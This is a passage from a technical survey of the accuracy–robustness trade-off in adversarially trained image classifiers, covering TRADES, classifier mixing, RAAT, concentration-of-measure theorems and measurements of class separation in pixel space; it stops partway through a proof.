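Zhang and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the two parts conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Stripes of width ε divide this interval, and their labels alternate, starting with negative.

With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes. The Bayes-optimal rule follows the stripes and makes no errors on unaltered inputs. But an attacker who can move an input by 0.1 can always push it into a neighbouring stripe, where the rule outputs the opposite label. An input at 0.25 is negative, and the attacker can move it to 0.35, where the rule outputs "positive". A rule that always outputs "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its output.

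| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal rule | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% |

No classifier has a robust error below 50% here. We can pair each input in a negative stripe with the positive input exactly 0.1 to its right. The attacker can present the right-hand point in both cases, and the classifier's answer there is wrong for one of the two.

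The input fully determines the label, unlike in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, so a perfectly accurate classifier exists. The conflict arises because the stripes are only as wide as the distance the attacker can move an input. If that distance were 0.02, the Bayes-optimal rule would fail only within 0.02 of the nine borders between stripes. Its robust error would be 36%, and it would have lower natural and robust error than the constant rule.

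### From the identity to a training loss

Gradient descent cannot minimise either part of the identity directly. Each is a count of errors, which stays flat under small changes to the network and then jumps. Zhang and colleagues replace the counts with a surrogate loss φ, a function that gradient descent can handle and that is at least 1 wherever its input is zero or negative. It must also be classification-calibrated, which means that minimising it leads to the more probable label for each input. The logistic loss is one example. They then prove that

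$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}\ \le\ \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f)-\mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big)+\mathbb{E}\max_{\lVert X'-X\rVert\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big)$$

The left side is the amount by which robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. In the first term on the right, ψ⁻¹ converts the surrogate loss's excess over its minimum on unaltered inputs into an error rate. The second term is large when some point within the budget gets a score with a different sign from the original input's score. It compares the two scores and does not use the label, so it also counts misclassified inputs near the boundary. The trainer chooses λ, which must be positive.

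The bound is tight in a worst-case sense. For any surrogate that shrinks to zero for large positive inputs, Zhang and colleagues can construct a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the two sides are equal up to an arbitrarily small constant. So no smaller bound built from the same quantities can hold for every distribution, though this one may still be loose on a particular dataset. When they tested the bound by training a network to tell the digit 1 from the digit 3 on MNIST, the two sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007. The robust error was only 0.0057 to 0.0066, so the bound was about twice as large as the quantity it limits.

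For more than two classes, the training loss becomes

$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\Big\{\mathcal{L}\big(f(X),Y\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\lVert X'-X\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(X),f(X')\big)\Big\}$$

where 𝓛 is the cross-entropy loss. The accuracy term compares the output on the unaltered picture with the label. The stability term compares the outputs on the unaltered and the attacked picture, and 1/λ is its weight. Adversarial training in the form that Mądry and colleagues used has only one term, which compares the output on the attacked picture with the label.

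Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a cat and 0.6 on the attacked version, with "dog" as the only other class. The accuracy term is −ln 0.9 = 0.105. The stability term is 0.551; it would be 0.325 if the attack had not changed the output. With a stability weight of 1, the total loss is 0.66. With a weight of 6, it is 3.41, with 97% of it from the stability term.

Training follows the same loop as ordinary adversarial training, but PGD now increases the disagreement between the two outputs. PGD cannot start from the original picture, because the stability term is smallest there and its gradient is zero, so the trainer first adds a little random noise. In the striped example, a stability weight near zero leads to the Bayes-optimal rule, and a very large one leads to the constant rule.

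### Accuracy at different stability weights

Zhang and colleagues trained a small residual network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at ten weights, using an L-infinity budget of 0.031 and testing with 20-step PGD. They repeated this on MNIST with a smaller network, a budget of 0.1 and 40 steps. The table gives seven of the ten settings, with accuracies in percent.

| Stability weight (1/λ) | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST standard | MNIST robust |
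|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 99.38 | 92.18 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 99.35 | 93.21 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 99.29 | 95.45 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 99.24 | 95.57 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

On CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18.2 points and lowered standard accuracy by 4.3. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only another 6.0 points and lowered standard accuracy by 5.3. On MNIST, standard accuracy changed by a quarter of a point over the whole range of weights.

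With the larger WideResNet-34-10, a weight of 1 gave 88.64% standard accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy, while a weight of 6 gave 84.92% and 56.61%. Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowered the 56.61% only to 56.43%, but AutoAttack later lowered it to 53.08%. Weak attacks could reverse the two networks' ranking on robust accuracy. Under one based on the L-BFGS optimisation routine, the network with a weight of 1 kept 84.41% accuracy and the one with a weight of 6 kept 81.58%.

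Zhang and colleagues also used TRADES in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where they took first place among about 2,000 submissions. The contest used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The attacks were the five best entries from the contest's attack track, and they could see only the label a model assigned to each image. Models were scored by the average L2 size of the change needed to make them err, and TRADES beat the runner-up by 11.41%. This was a good independent test against attackers limited to labels, but the score didn't measure how much standard accuracy the winning model lost.

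### One method's curve and a limit on every method

The CIFAR-10 table traces a curve, along which robust accuracy rises as standard accuracy falls. Some curve of this kind is almost built into the method. Let A be the accuracy term and S the stability term, and suppose f₁ minimises A + w₁S and f₂ minimises A + w₂S, with w₂ larger than w₁. Then

$$A(f_1)+w_1S(f_1)\le A(f_2)+w_1S(f_2),\qquad A(f_2)+w_2S(f_2)\le A(f_1)+w_2S(f_1)$$

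Adding the two inequalities gives (w₂ − w₁)(S(f₂) − S(f₁)) ≤ 0. The larger weight therefore never makes the stability term worse, and by the left inequality it never makes the accuracy term better. The same holds for any two quantities, even if S were a penalty unrelated to attacks, so a trade-off that appears when the weight is varied is weak evidence that robustness and accuracy must conflict. The argument applies to exact minima of the training loss, which test accuracy follows only roughly.

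The claim that no method can leave the curve is much stronger. In the striped example one can prove such a limit, because no classifier can get below 50% robust error. Nobody has a proof like this for the TRADES curve on CIFAR-10, and a single better method would refute the claim for a given network and dataset. TRADES itself improved on an older result in this way. Mądry and colleagues' network, which had the same architecture, reached 87.30% standard accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under the same 20-step PGD test. TRADES at a weight of 1 beat it on both. There may still be some outer limit, since moving the curve once does not prove that it can move indefinitely.

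### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

One way to move the curve needs no new robust training. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, run an ordinary and a robust network on the same picture and average their output probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mix}}(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{ord}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(x)$$

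No permitted change to a picture can alter the mixture's label if α is at least one half and the robust network's margin, the gap between its two highest probabilities, stays at or above (1 − α)/α for every such change. At worst, the ordinary network gives a wrong class a probability of 1, which adds 1 − α to that class's probability in the mixture. The robust network's margin, multiplied by its weight α, is at least as large, so the label holds. With α = 0.6, the required margin is 0.67.

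The mixture helps because robust networks tend to have large margins when they are right and small ones when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues found that a robust ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 had an average margin of 0.768 on pictures it classified correctly under PGD, and 0.434 on unaltered pictures it got wrong. The ordinary network had an average margin of 0.982 on unaltered pictures it got right. Suppose α = 0.6 and the margins equal these averages. When only the ordinary network gets an unaltered picture right, it contributes 0.4 × 0.982 = 0.39 for the correct class and the robust network contributes 0.6 × 0.434 = 0.26 against it, so the mixture answers correctly. Under attack, the robust network contributes 0.6 × 0.768 = 0.46 for the correct class, more than the 0.4 that the ordinary network can contribute against it.

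Bai and colleagues then mixed two WideResNet-34-10 networks, one trained normally and one trained with TRADES at a weight of 6. As α varied, the mixture's curve met the TRADES curve at both ends, where the models are identical, and lay well above it in between. One setting had about 92.5% standard accuracy and 50% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Its standard accuracy was roughly four points higher than that of TRADES at a weight of 1, and its robust accuracy was about the same.

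In the full method, adaptive smoothing, a small extra network chooses α for each picture. Bai and colleagues prove that some choice of α makes the mixture right whenever either network is right, provided no point lies within the budget of two inputs with different labels. But the α in their proof depends on the correct label, so the proof doesn't give a way to choose α when the label is unknown.

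Bai and colleagues adapted the small network from a detector of adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner had shown how to fool such detectors, so the choice of attack matters. Bai and colleagues tested with PGD, first without and then with access to the small network's gradient, and with AutoAttack on the complete system. They also wrote an adaptive version of AutoAttack with an extra loss that pushes α down, towards the vulnerable ordinary network. They report that the system resists the kinds of attack it was trained on, but this does not show how it would do against a very different one.

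*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) dropped the additional network. It replaces the ordinary network's probabilities with 1 for its top class and 0 for the others, so the robust network determines the label only where its margin is large enough. A formula with three adjustable numbers widens the difference between the robust network's large and small margins. Fitting these numbers requires attacking about 1,000 images, which took an hour on one graphics processor for CIFAR-100, and running a search that takes seconds.

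The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-100 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Both use the most robust CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench as their robust component.

| Model | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network alone | 75.2 | 42.7 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 85.2 | 38.7 |
| MixedNUTS | 83.1 | 41.8 |

On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has 95.19% standard and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with 93.27% and 71.07% for its robust component. On ImageNet, it made 12% fewer errors than its robust component on ordinary images and 2.6% more under attack. Bunzel says MixedNUTS loses the least standard accuracy of any CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, scoring 4.27 points below the best ordinary model. That gap corresponds to a standard accuracy of 95.23%, not 95.19%, so the figure may belong to the almost equally accurate adaptive-smoothing model.

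Mixing lowers natural error but raises boundary error by more. For MixedNUTS on CIFAR-10, natural error fell from 6.73% to 4.81% while boundary error rose from 22.20% to 25.48%. The method recovers much of the lost standard accuracy, but it has not made a network more robust than its robust component under the attack used in training.

Some of the improvement comes from extra data, because Bai and colleagues chose ordinary networks trained on data outside the robust network's training set. A mixture also runs two networks, which adds at least 25% to the computation for each picture. To test whether size alone explained the gain, they trained a TRADES model as large as the whole mixture, and it did no better than the smaller one. They suspect that the training schedule did not suit the larger network, so the result is weak evidence against that explanation.

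MixedNUTS was evaluated more carefully than most earlier defences. Turning the ordinary network's output into zeros and a one removes its gradient, much as rounding does, so Bai and colleagues modified AutoAttack to get around that step. The margin condition also helps, because an attacker has to reduce the margin of an adversarially trained network, and attacks on such networks are fairly reliable. Still, the condition is a guarantee only if the margins are certified, and Bai and colleagues estimated them with an attack. They also designed both the defence and the adaptive attack used to test it.

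### Robust Alignment

In *Robust Alignment* (April 2026), Wang, Ye and colleagues tried to improve the trade-off by changing how a single network is trained. They focused on training pictures close to the decision boundary, defined as those that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget (0.8/255) can make the network misclassify. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and reduced the attack on these pictures to a tenth of the budget or to nothing, robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable small attack raised standard accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other pictures made the network much less robust. Since the data and the network stayed the same, the result suggests that at least some of the loss of accuracy comes from how adversarial training treats these borderline pictures.

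The RAAT method uses a reduced, fixed attack on borderline pictures and adds a consistency term to the loss. For each training picture, the trainer uses standard data augmentation to make two randomly altered copies, attacks both and blends the results. The consistency term encourages the network's output on this blend to match the same blend of its outputs on the two copies before the attack.

On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues report that RAAT has 58.53% standard accuracy and 25.65% accuracy under AutoAttack, a mean of 42.09%. They compare it with nine earlier methods, using figures from other papers, and the highest mean among those is 41.59%. Three of the nine have higher standard accuracy than RAAT, but their robust accuracy is at most 23.75%. Three others are slightly more robust, with standard accuracy of at most 56.54%. Ranking by the mean gives standard and robust accuracy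 equal weight.

Their own reproductions are a fairer comparison, because the same group ran all the methods. Cons-AT, the strongest baseline here, trains a network to give similar outputs on two attacked copies of a picture. The figures are percentages averaged over three runs on CIFAR-100.

| Method | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet-28-10, standard | WideResNet-28-10, AutoAttack |
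|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 56.56 | 25.02 | 59.95 | 27.27 |
| TRADES | 55.39 | 24.51 | 59.51 | 27.71 |
| Cons-AT | 58.53 | 25.39 | 60.84 | 27.74 |
| RAAT | 58.53 | 25.65 | 59.89 | 27.81 |

With ResNet-18, RAAT and Cons-AT have the same standard accuracy, and their robust accuracy differs by 0.26 points, which is no more than the variation between runs. With the larger network, RAAT's standard accuracy is 0.95 points lower than Cons-AT's, and their robust accuracy is almost identical. The ranking of nine methods by mean did not include Cons-AT, whose 41.96% would have come second.

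The evidence is stronger for a version of RAAT built on a better training recipe. With a variant of ResNet-18, it reached 82.76% standard and 51.65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 82.27% and 50.75% for the most robust earlier method in the comparison. On CIFAR-100 it gained about half a percentage point on both measures. Another earlier method in the CIFAR-10 comparison had higher standard accuracy, 84.06%, but lower robust accuracy, 49.82%.

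Wang and colleagues tested RAAT with PGD, AutoAttack and another standard attack, but reported no attack designed specifically for it. This matters less than it would for a mixture or a detector, because RAAT changes only the training and adds no component to the finished network that could hide its gradients. The larger uncertainty is whether the results hold at larger scale, since these are small networks trained without generated images. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, the basic method beat Cons-AT on CIFAR-10 in both standard accuracy (87.54% against 86.90%) and accuracy under AutoAttack (51.76% against 50.83%), but it had lower standard accuracy than Cons-AT on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

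## Theorems that any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples in high dimensions

The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues proved comes from features that an attacker can reverse. In 2018, several other groups traced adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Their theorems apply to every classifier, however it is designed or trained. In the simplest case, the data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, and if the classifier misclassifies 1% of the sphere, almost every input is very close to one it misclassifies.

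### Concentration of measure on a sphere

On a globe, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface extends only 11.5 degrees from the pole, so a point on the equator is 78.5 degrees from the cap's edge.

On the unit sphere in d = 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, the same cap reaches almost to the equator. The squared coordinates of any point on this sphere add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√d, or 0.018. The height of a random point above the equator is one such coordinate and is roughly normally distributed, so 98% of the sphere lies within 2.33/√d, or 0.042, of the equator. A cap that covers the top 1% must therefore start at that height, and its edge is only 2.4 degrees from the equator.

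The average point on the sphere is about 0.042 from this cap, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. An attacker who can move a point by 0.084 can reach the cap from 99% of the sphere.

Any other error region that covers 1% of the surface, such as a scatter of small patches, is on average at least as close to the other points as the cap is. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how little a region can grow when one adds every point within a given distance of it. In many high-dimensional spaces, any region that covers a fixed share of the space lies close to almost every point, a general phenomenon called concentration of measure.

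If the 1% region is the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong, a typical input is at most about 0.042 from an error. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, to one in a million, only about doubles this bound, to 0.086.

### Four theorems from 2018

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, applied this argument to classifiers. Their data lie on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. If it errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point there to the nearest error is at most about

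$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt d}$$

A network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no mistakes on 20 million test points. PGD, restricted to the sphere, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the two closest were 1.25 apart. At an error rate of one in 10 million, the formula gives a maximum distance of 0.23.

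The theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier, and one exists for this problem. A network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid learned a perfect classifier when it was trained on unlimited data. When it was trained on a million points, its estimated error rate was below one in a billion, but its boundary was misplaced along most of the 500 axes, and attacks succeeded.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the result to any space in which measure concentrates. Suppose that more than 99% of the space lies within a distance b of any region that covers at least half of it, and that the classifier errs on 1% of the space. If fewer than half of all points were within b of an error, the remaining points would cover more than half of the space, so more than 99% of the space would lie within b of them. That would include some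 of the errors, which is impossible because the remaining points are all farther than b from any error. So at least half of the points are within b of an error, and applying the first assumption to those points shows that more than 99% are within 2b of one.

This argument also covers inputs whose d values are drawn independently, where an attacker needs to change only a number of values proportional to √d. Photographs are not inputs of this kind, because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

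In the same year, Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi proved a similar theorem for Gaussian inputs and extended it to pictures that a smooth generative model makes from Gaussian noise. According to Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, the Fawzis also estimated the smoothness of generative models for CIFAR-10 to get approximate limits on the robustness of any classifier. Those limits hold for the generated pictures, which may differ from real photographs.

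Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, considered pictures with d values between 0 and 1, which together form a cube. They chose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class, on a scale where a class spread evenly over the entire cube has a density of 1. With probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

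a random picture from the class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a point with another label. The published theorem has an extra factor of 2 in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, identify as a misprint.

If two classes were each spread evenly over half the cube, U would be 2. The theorem would then guarantee that at least 71% of a class is either misclassified or can be successfully attacked at ε = 0.5, and at least 98.6% at ε = 1. In a CIFAR-sized image, an L2 change of 1 spread evenly over all the values changes each by less than five of the 255 intensity steps.

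The four theorems differ in the data they cover and in what they count as a successful attack.

| Theorem | Data | Successful attack | Covers error-free classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even spread over a sphere | Reaches a point that the classifier gets wrong | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any space where measure concentrates | Reaches a point that the classifier gets wrong | No |
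| Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi | Gaussian, or smoothly generated from Gaussian noise | Changes the classifier's answer | Yes |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Any class with limited density on a sphere or cube | Reaches a point that the classifier does not assign to the original class | Yes |

Two of these results link vulnerability to any error, so a more accurate classifier can be more robust. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that reducing test error is the only way to make a classifier much more robust on their dataset. The other two results limit robustness for accurate and inaccurate classifiers alike, so none of the four describes a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

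In the artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, more accurate classifiers are less robust. The attacker moves an input to a place where the other label is more probable. Tsipras and colleagues still count the original label as correct there, so a classifier that changes its answer has failed, but under the definition Gilmer's group used, it has made no mistake. The two definitions agree when the allowed changes never alter the true label, which is the usual assumption for photographs.

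### Why the bounds say little about photographs

The strength of the theorem on the cube depends on its assumption about density. A class that occupies a region of volume V must have a density of at least 1/V somewhere, so a class confined to a tiny region has a very large U.

Suppose each of the 3,072 pixel values is confined, across all images in a class, to an interval half as wide as its full range. The class then fits into a volume of 0.5³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁹²⁵, so its maximum density U is at least 10⁹²⁵. The theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example stays below zero until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance of 22.6 between two random points in the cube. Even if the interval were 90% of the full range, the bound would become positive only at an ε of about 10, which is 20 times the L2 budget on RobustBench.

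The theorem is weaker still for L-infinity attacks, where the same formula gives a negative bound at ε = 8/255 even if U is 1. Shafahi and colleagues also give a tighter version that uses the share of the cube assigned to each class. If ten classes filled the cube evenly and a classifier separated them perfectly, this version would guarantee successful attacks on only about 13% of pictures. They show that some regions of the cube do expand this slowly under L-infinity changes, so the weakness does not come only from the proof.

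They also used enlarged MNIST digits to test whether the number of dimensions is what matters. Replacing each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of copies quadruples the number of dimensions and doubles every L2 distance. They proved that the best possible robustness also doubles, so fooling the best classifier is as hard as before relative to the size of the picture. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the larger digits. For adversarially trained networks, the change needed to fool them roughly doubled each time the picture's width doubled, as in the theorem.

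CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable than digit classifiers, with or without adversarial training, even when the digits were enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels so that both kinds of image had similar dimension (3,072 values for CIFAR-10 and 3,136 for the digits). Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of natural photographs, which are more varied and spread out, while the digits occupy a small region of the cube of possible images. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the limit depends on the dataset, the attacker's strength and the norm, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real pictures.

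### Measuring concentration in MNIST and CIFAR-10

How concentrated a real dataset is can be estimated from samples. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, defined the quantity to estimate as

$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\inf\big\{\mu(E_\varepsilon)\ :\ \mu(E)\ge\alpha\big\}$$

The share of images in a region E is μ(E), and E_ε is E plus every point within ε of it. The function h(α, ε) is the smallest possible μ(E_ε) among regions with μ(E) of at least α. A classifier with an error rate of α must have a robust error of at least h(α, ε). For images distributed uniformly on the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, h(1%, 0.042) is about 50%.

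Nobody can search every possible region, so they searched a simpler family. For the L-infinity norm, they grouped the densest clusters of images, drew a box around each, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. Any region found this way gives an upper estimate of h, because a better region may exist. They proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the numbers of boxes and images grow together.

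The table compares these regions with trained networks that have a similar standard error. Mądry and colleagues trained the networks in the two L-infinity rows, and Schott and colleagues trained the network in the third row. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and budget | Network, standard error | Network, robust error | Region found, share of pictures | Region after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
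| MNIST, L-infinity 0.3 | 1.20 | 10.70 | 1.35 | 8.28 |
| MNIST, L2 1.5 | 1.00 | 20.00 | 1.08 | 2.12 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 12.70 | 52.96 | 14.22 | 29.21 |

In the first row, the MNIST network appears to be close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, concentration accounts for at most 29 of the 53 percentage points of robust error, and more than 14 of those are standard error.

The 2019 method was a poor estimator when Prescott and colleagues tested it on artificial Gaussian data with 784 dimensions, where the answer is known. At an L-infinity budget of one standard deviation, a region containing half of the data must grow to cover at least 84.13% of it. The 2019 method found only regions that grew to cover all of it. Their own method, which searches half-spaces (regions on one side of a flat boundary), found one that grew to cover 84.18%.

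Half-spaces work well because pictures vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the average brightness of a set of photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of 0.12, and a classifier errs only on the brightest 5%. An attacker who raises every pixel value by 8/255 increases the average brightness by 0.031, about a quarter of a standard deviation, so only about 8% of the photographs are vulnerable. Points on a high-dimensional sphere vary by the same tiny amount in every direction, so no such direction exists there.

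With this method, Prescott and colleagues found a region containing 5.22% of CIFAR-10 images, and expanding it by 8/255 raised that share to only 6.28%. The best region found by the earlier method went from 5.94% to 18.13%. On MNIST at 0.3, the new region went from 1.25% to 1.75%, while the earlier one went from 1.15% to 7.24%. The MNIST network had therefore seemed close to the limit largely because the earlier estimate was loose.

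These figures are strong evidence that concentration of measure is not the main cause of low robust accuracy on these datasets. They do not prove that anyone can train a network with a robust error near 6%, because building the classifier that corresponds to the region requires knowing the true labels. That classifier gives the true label everywhere outside the region and a wrong label inside it. Both studies also assume that changes within the budget never change an image's true label.

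### A robust classifier needs classes of small volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, approached the question from the other direction and asked what the data must look like if a robust classifier exists. Suppose all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and a classifier has a robust error of at most δ against L2 changes of size ε. For at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ of its inputs must then lie in a set with volume at most

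$$C\,e^{-d\varepsilon}$$

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. They call such data "concentrated", which can be confusing, because it means that a class is packed into a small volume. The concentration of measure in the 2018 theorems requires data that are spread out.

The proof uses the fact that shrinking a high-dimensional region removes nearly all of its volume. A correctly classified input resists every attack of size less than ε only if it is at least ε from the boundary of the region assigned to its class. If that region is a ball of radius 1 and ε is 0.1, the safe inputs lie in a ball of radius 0.9. In 3,072 dimensions, the smaller ball has 0.9³⁰⁷² times the volume of the larger one, which is less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰. The Brunn–Minkowski theorem extends this to regions of any shape.

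Small volume alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. If at least a share 1 − δ of each class lies in its own set, and at most a share γ lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets, some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. Measurements on image samples, discussed later, suggest that the classes are far apart in pixel space.

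They also constructed an example where the bound by Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing because U is infinite. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a point P on a high-dimensional sphere, with a density that rises without limit towards P. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary at a distance of 0.2 from P classifies nearly everything correctly even if an attacker can move each input by 0.1, because almost all of the second class lies near the equator relative to P.

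The theorem reveals little about the data when the classifier is very simple. If 95% of the pictures show dogs, a rule that always answers "dog" has a robust error of 5%, and C is the entire space. The positive result proves that a robust classifier exists but doesn't give a general way to find one. Pal and colleagues argue that because people recognise photographs robustly, photographs must be packed into small volumes.

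### Higher resolution and untrained networks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this last claim. They reduced images from three datasets (vegetable seeds, dishes of food, and pictures from ten image generators) to several sizes. For each class, they computed the volume V of the smallest box that contains all its images and is aligned with the main directions of variation. They reported −ln V divided by the number of values per image. For the seed photographs, the average rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the volume shrank faster than exponentially with the number of values.

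At 0.80, the bound on the cube guarantees nothing until the typical change to each value reaches about half of the full range. The attacks in the same study succeeded with typical changes of about 1% or less. The volume estimates are probably too low, because the study had only 300 original photographs per class and added altered copies, such as rotated and cropped versions. Even so, the difference is so large that a better estimate is unlikely to close it.

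They then trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four kinds of training or defence, four resolutions and the three datasets, and searched for the smallest change that fooled each one. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change needed to fool 90% of the correctly classified pictures fell as resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, by a factor of about 6 for food photographs and over 20 for generated pictures. On the food photographs, the typical change to each pixel value fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 intensity steps out of 255.

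Higher resolution made networks easier to fool, although the theorems that would explain this don't apply to the data. In the enlarged digits, the extra pixels only repeat existing ones, so fooling the best possible classifier takes the same change per value at every size. If a smaller change fooled the networks at larger sizes, the cause would be the networks. Real photographs also gain fine detail at higher resolution, which a network may learn to rely on. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from the data and how much from the networks.

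Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, traces the weakness to the networks themselves. The result concerns untrained convolutional networks with random weights, which apply the same small filter at every position of the input. Rotating the input in the right way has the same effect as rotating the random filters, and the rotated filters are as probable as the originals, so a fixed input behaves like a random point among all its rotated versions. If the network's internal functions are symmetric around zero, its output is positive for half of those versions and negative for the other half. By concentration of measure, a typical point is close to both halves.

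The distance in this theorem shrinks as the number of values at each input position grows. A colour photograph has only three values per pixel, and with so few the theorem allows changes larger than the photograph itself. The theorem also covers only untrained networks, because training changes the weights and the symmetry behind the proof no longer holds. It proves that adversarial examples exist but gives no method for finding them.

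## The finding that image classes are far apart in pixel space

The conflict that Tsipras and colleagues proved between accuracy and robustness requires classes that overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked four image datasets for signs of overlap and found that images from different classes are much farther apart than any attacker in the usual tests can move them. They concluded that the trade-off is not inherent and comes from current training methods.

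### Measuring the distance between classes

For each training and test picture, Yang and colleagues found the closest training picture from another class, measured in the L-infinity norm. They call a dataset r-separated if pictures from different classes are always at least 2r apart.

Two CIFAR-10 images are close in the L-infinity norm only if all 3,072 of their values nearly agree. If 3,071 values are identical and the last differs by 54 of the 255 steps, the images are 0.212 apart.

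In the table, pixel values run from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the Restricted ImageNet images are 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset | Budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Mean distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.479 |
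| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.274 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.492 |

In every dataset, the smallest distance between training images of different classes is more than twice the attacker's budget, so no attacker in these tests can move two such images to the same point. On CIFAR-10, the attacker would need to change pixel values by 27 steps instead of the 8 allowed. The same is true of MNIST even at the budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used, since its smallest distance is 0.737, which is more than twice 0.3.

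Yang and colleagues removed a few pictures before measuring the distances between classes. In SVHN, they dropped three of the 73,257 training pictures to get the 0.094 in the table. One SVHN picture appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another picture of a 5 has a near neighbour wrongly labelled as a 1. In Restricted ImageNet, they found three pictures that appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other very noisy ones. Removing them is reasonable if the question is whether the true classes overlap, because the duplicates are labelling errors.

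### A perfect classifier for separated classes

Yang and colleagues proved that if a whole data distribution is r-separated, some classifier has perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at a budget of r. Let 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ be the set of all possible pictures of class i, and let dist(x, 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾) be the distance from x to the closest of them. The classifier picks the closest class:

$$g(x)=\arg\min_{i}\ \mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

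An unaltered picture x of class y belongs to 𝒳⁽ʸ⁾, so its distance to its own class is zero. Its distance to every other class is at least 2r, and the classifier is right. Suppose an attacker changes x to x′, moving it by less than r. By the triangle inequality, for every other class j,

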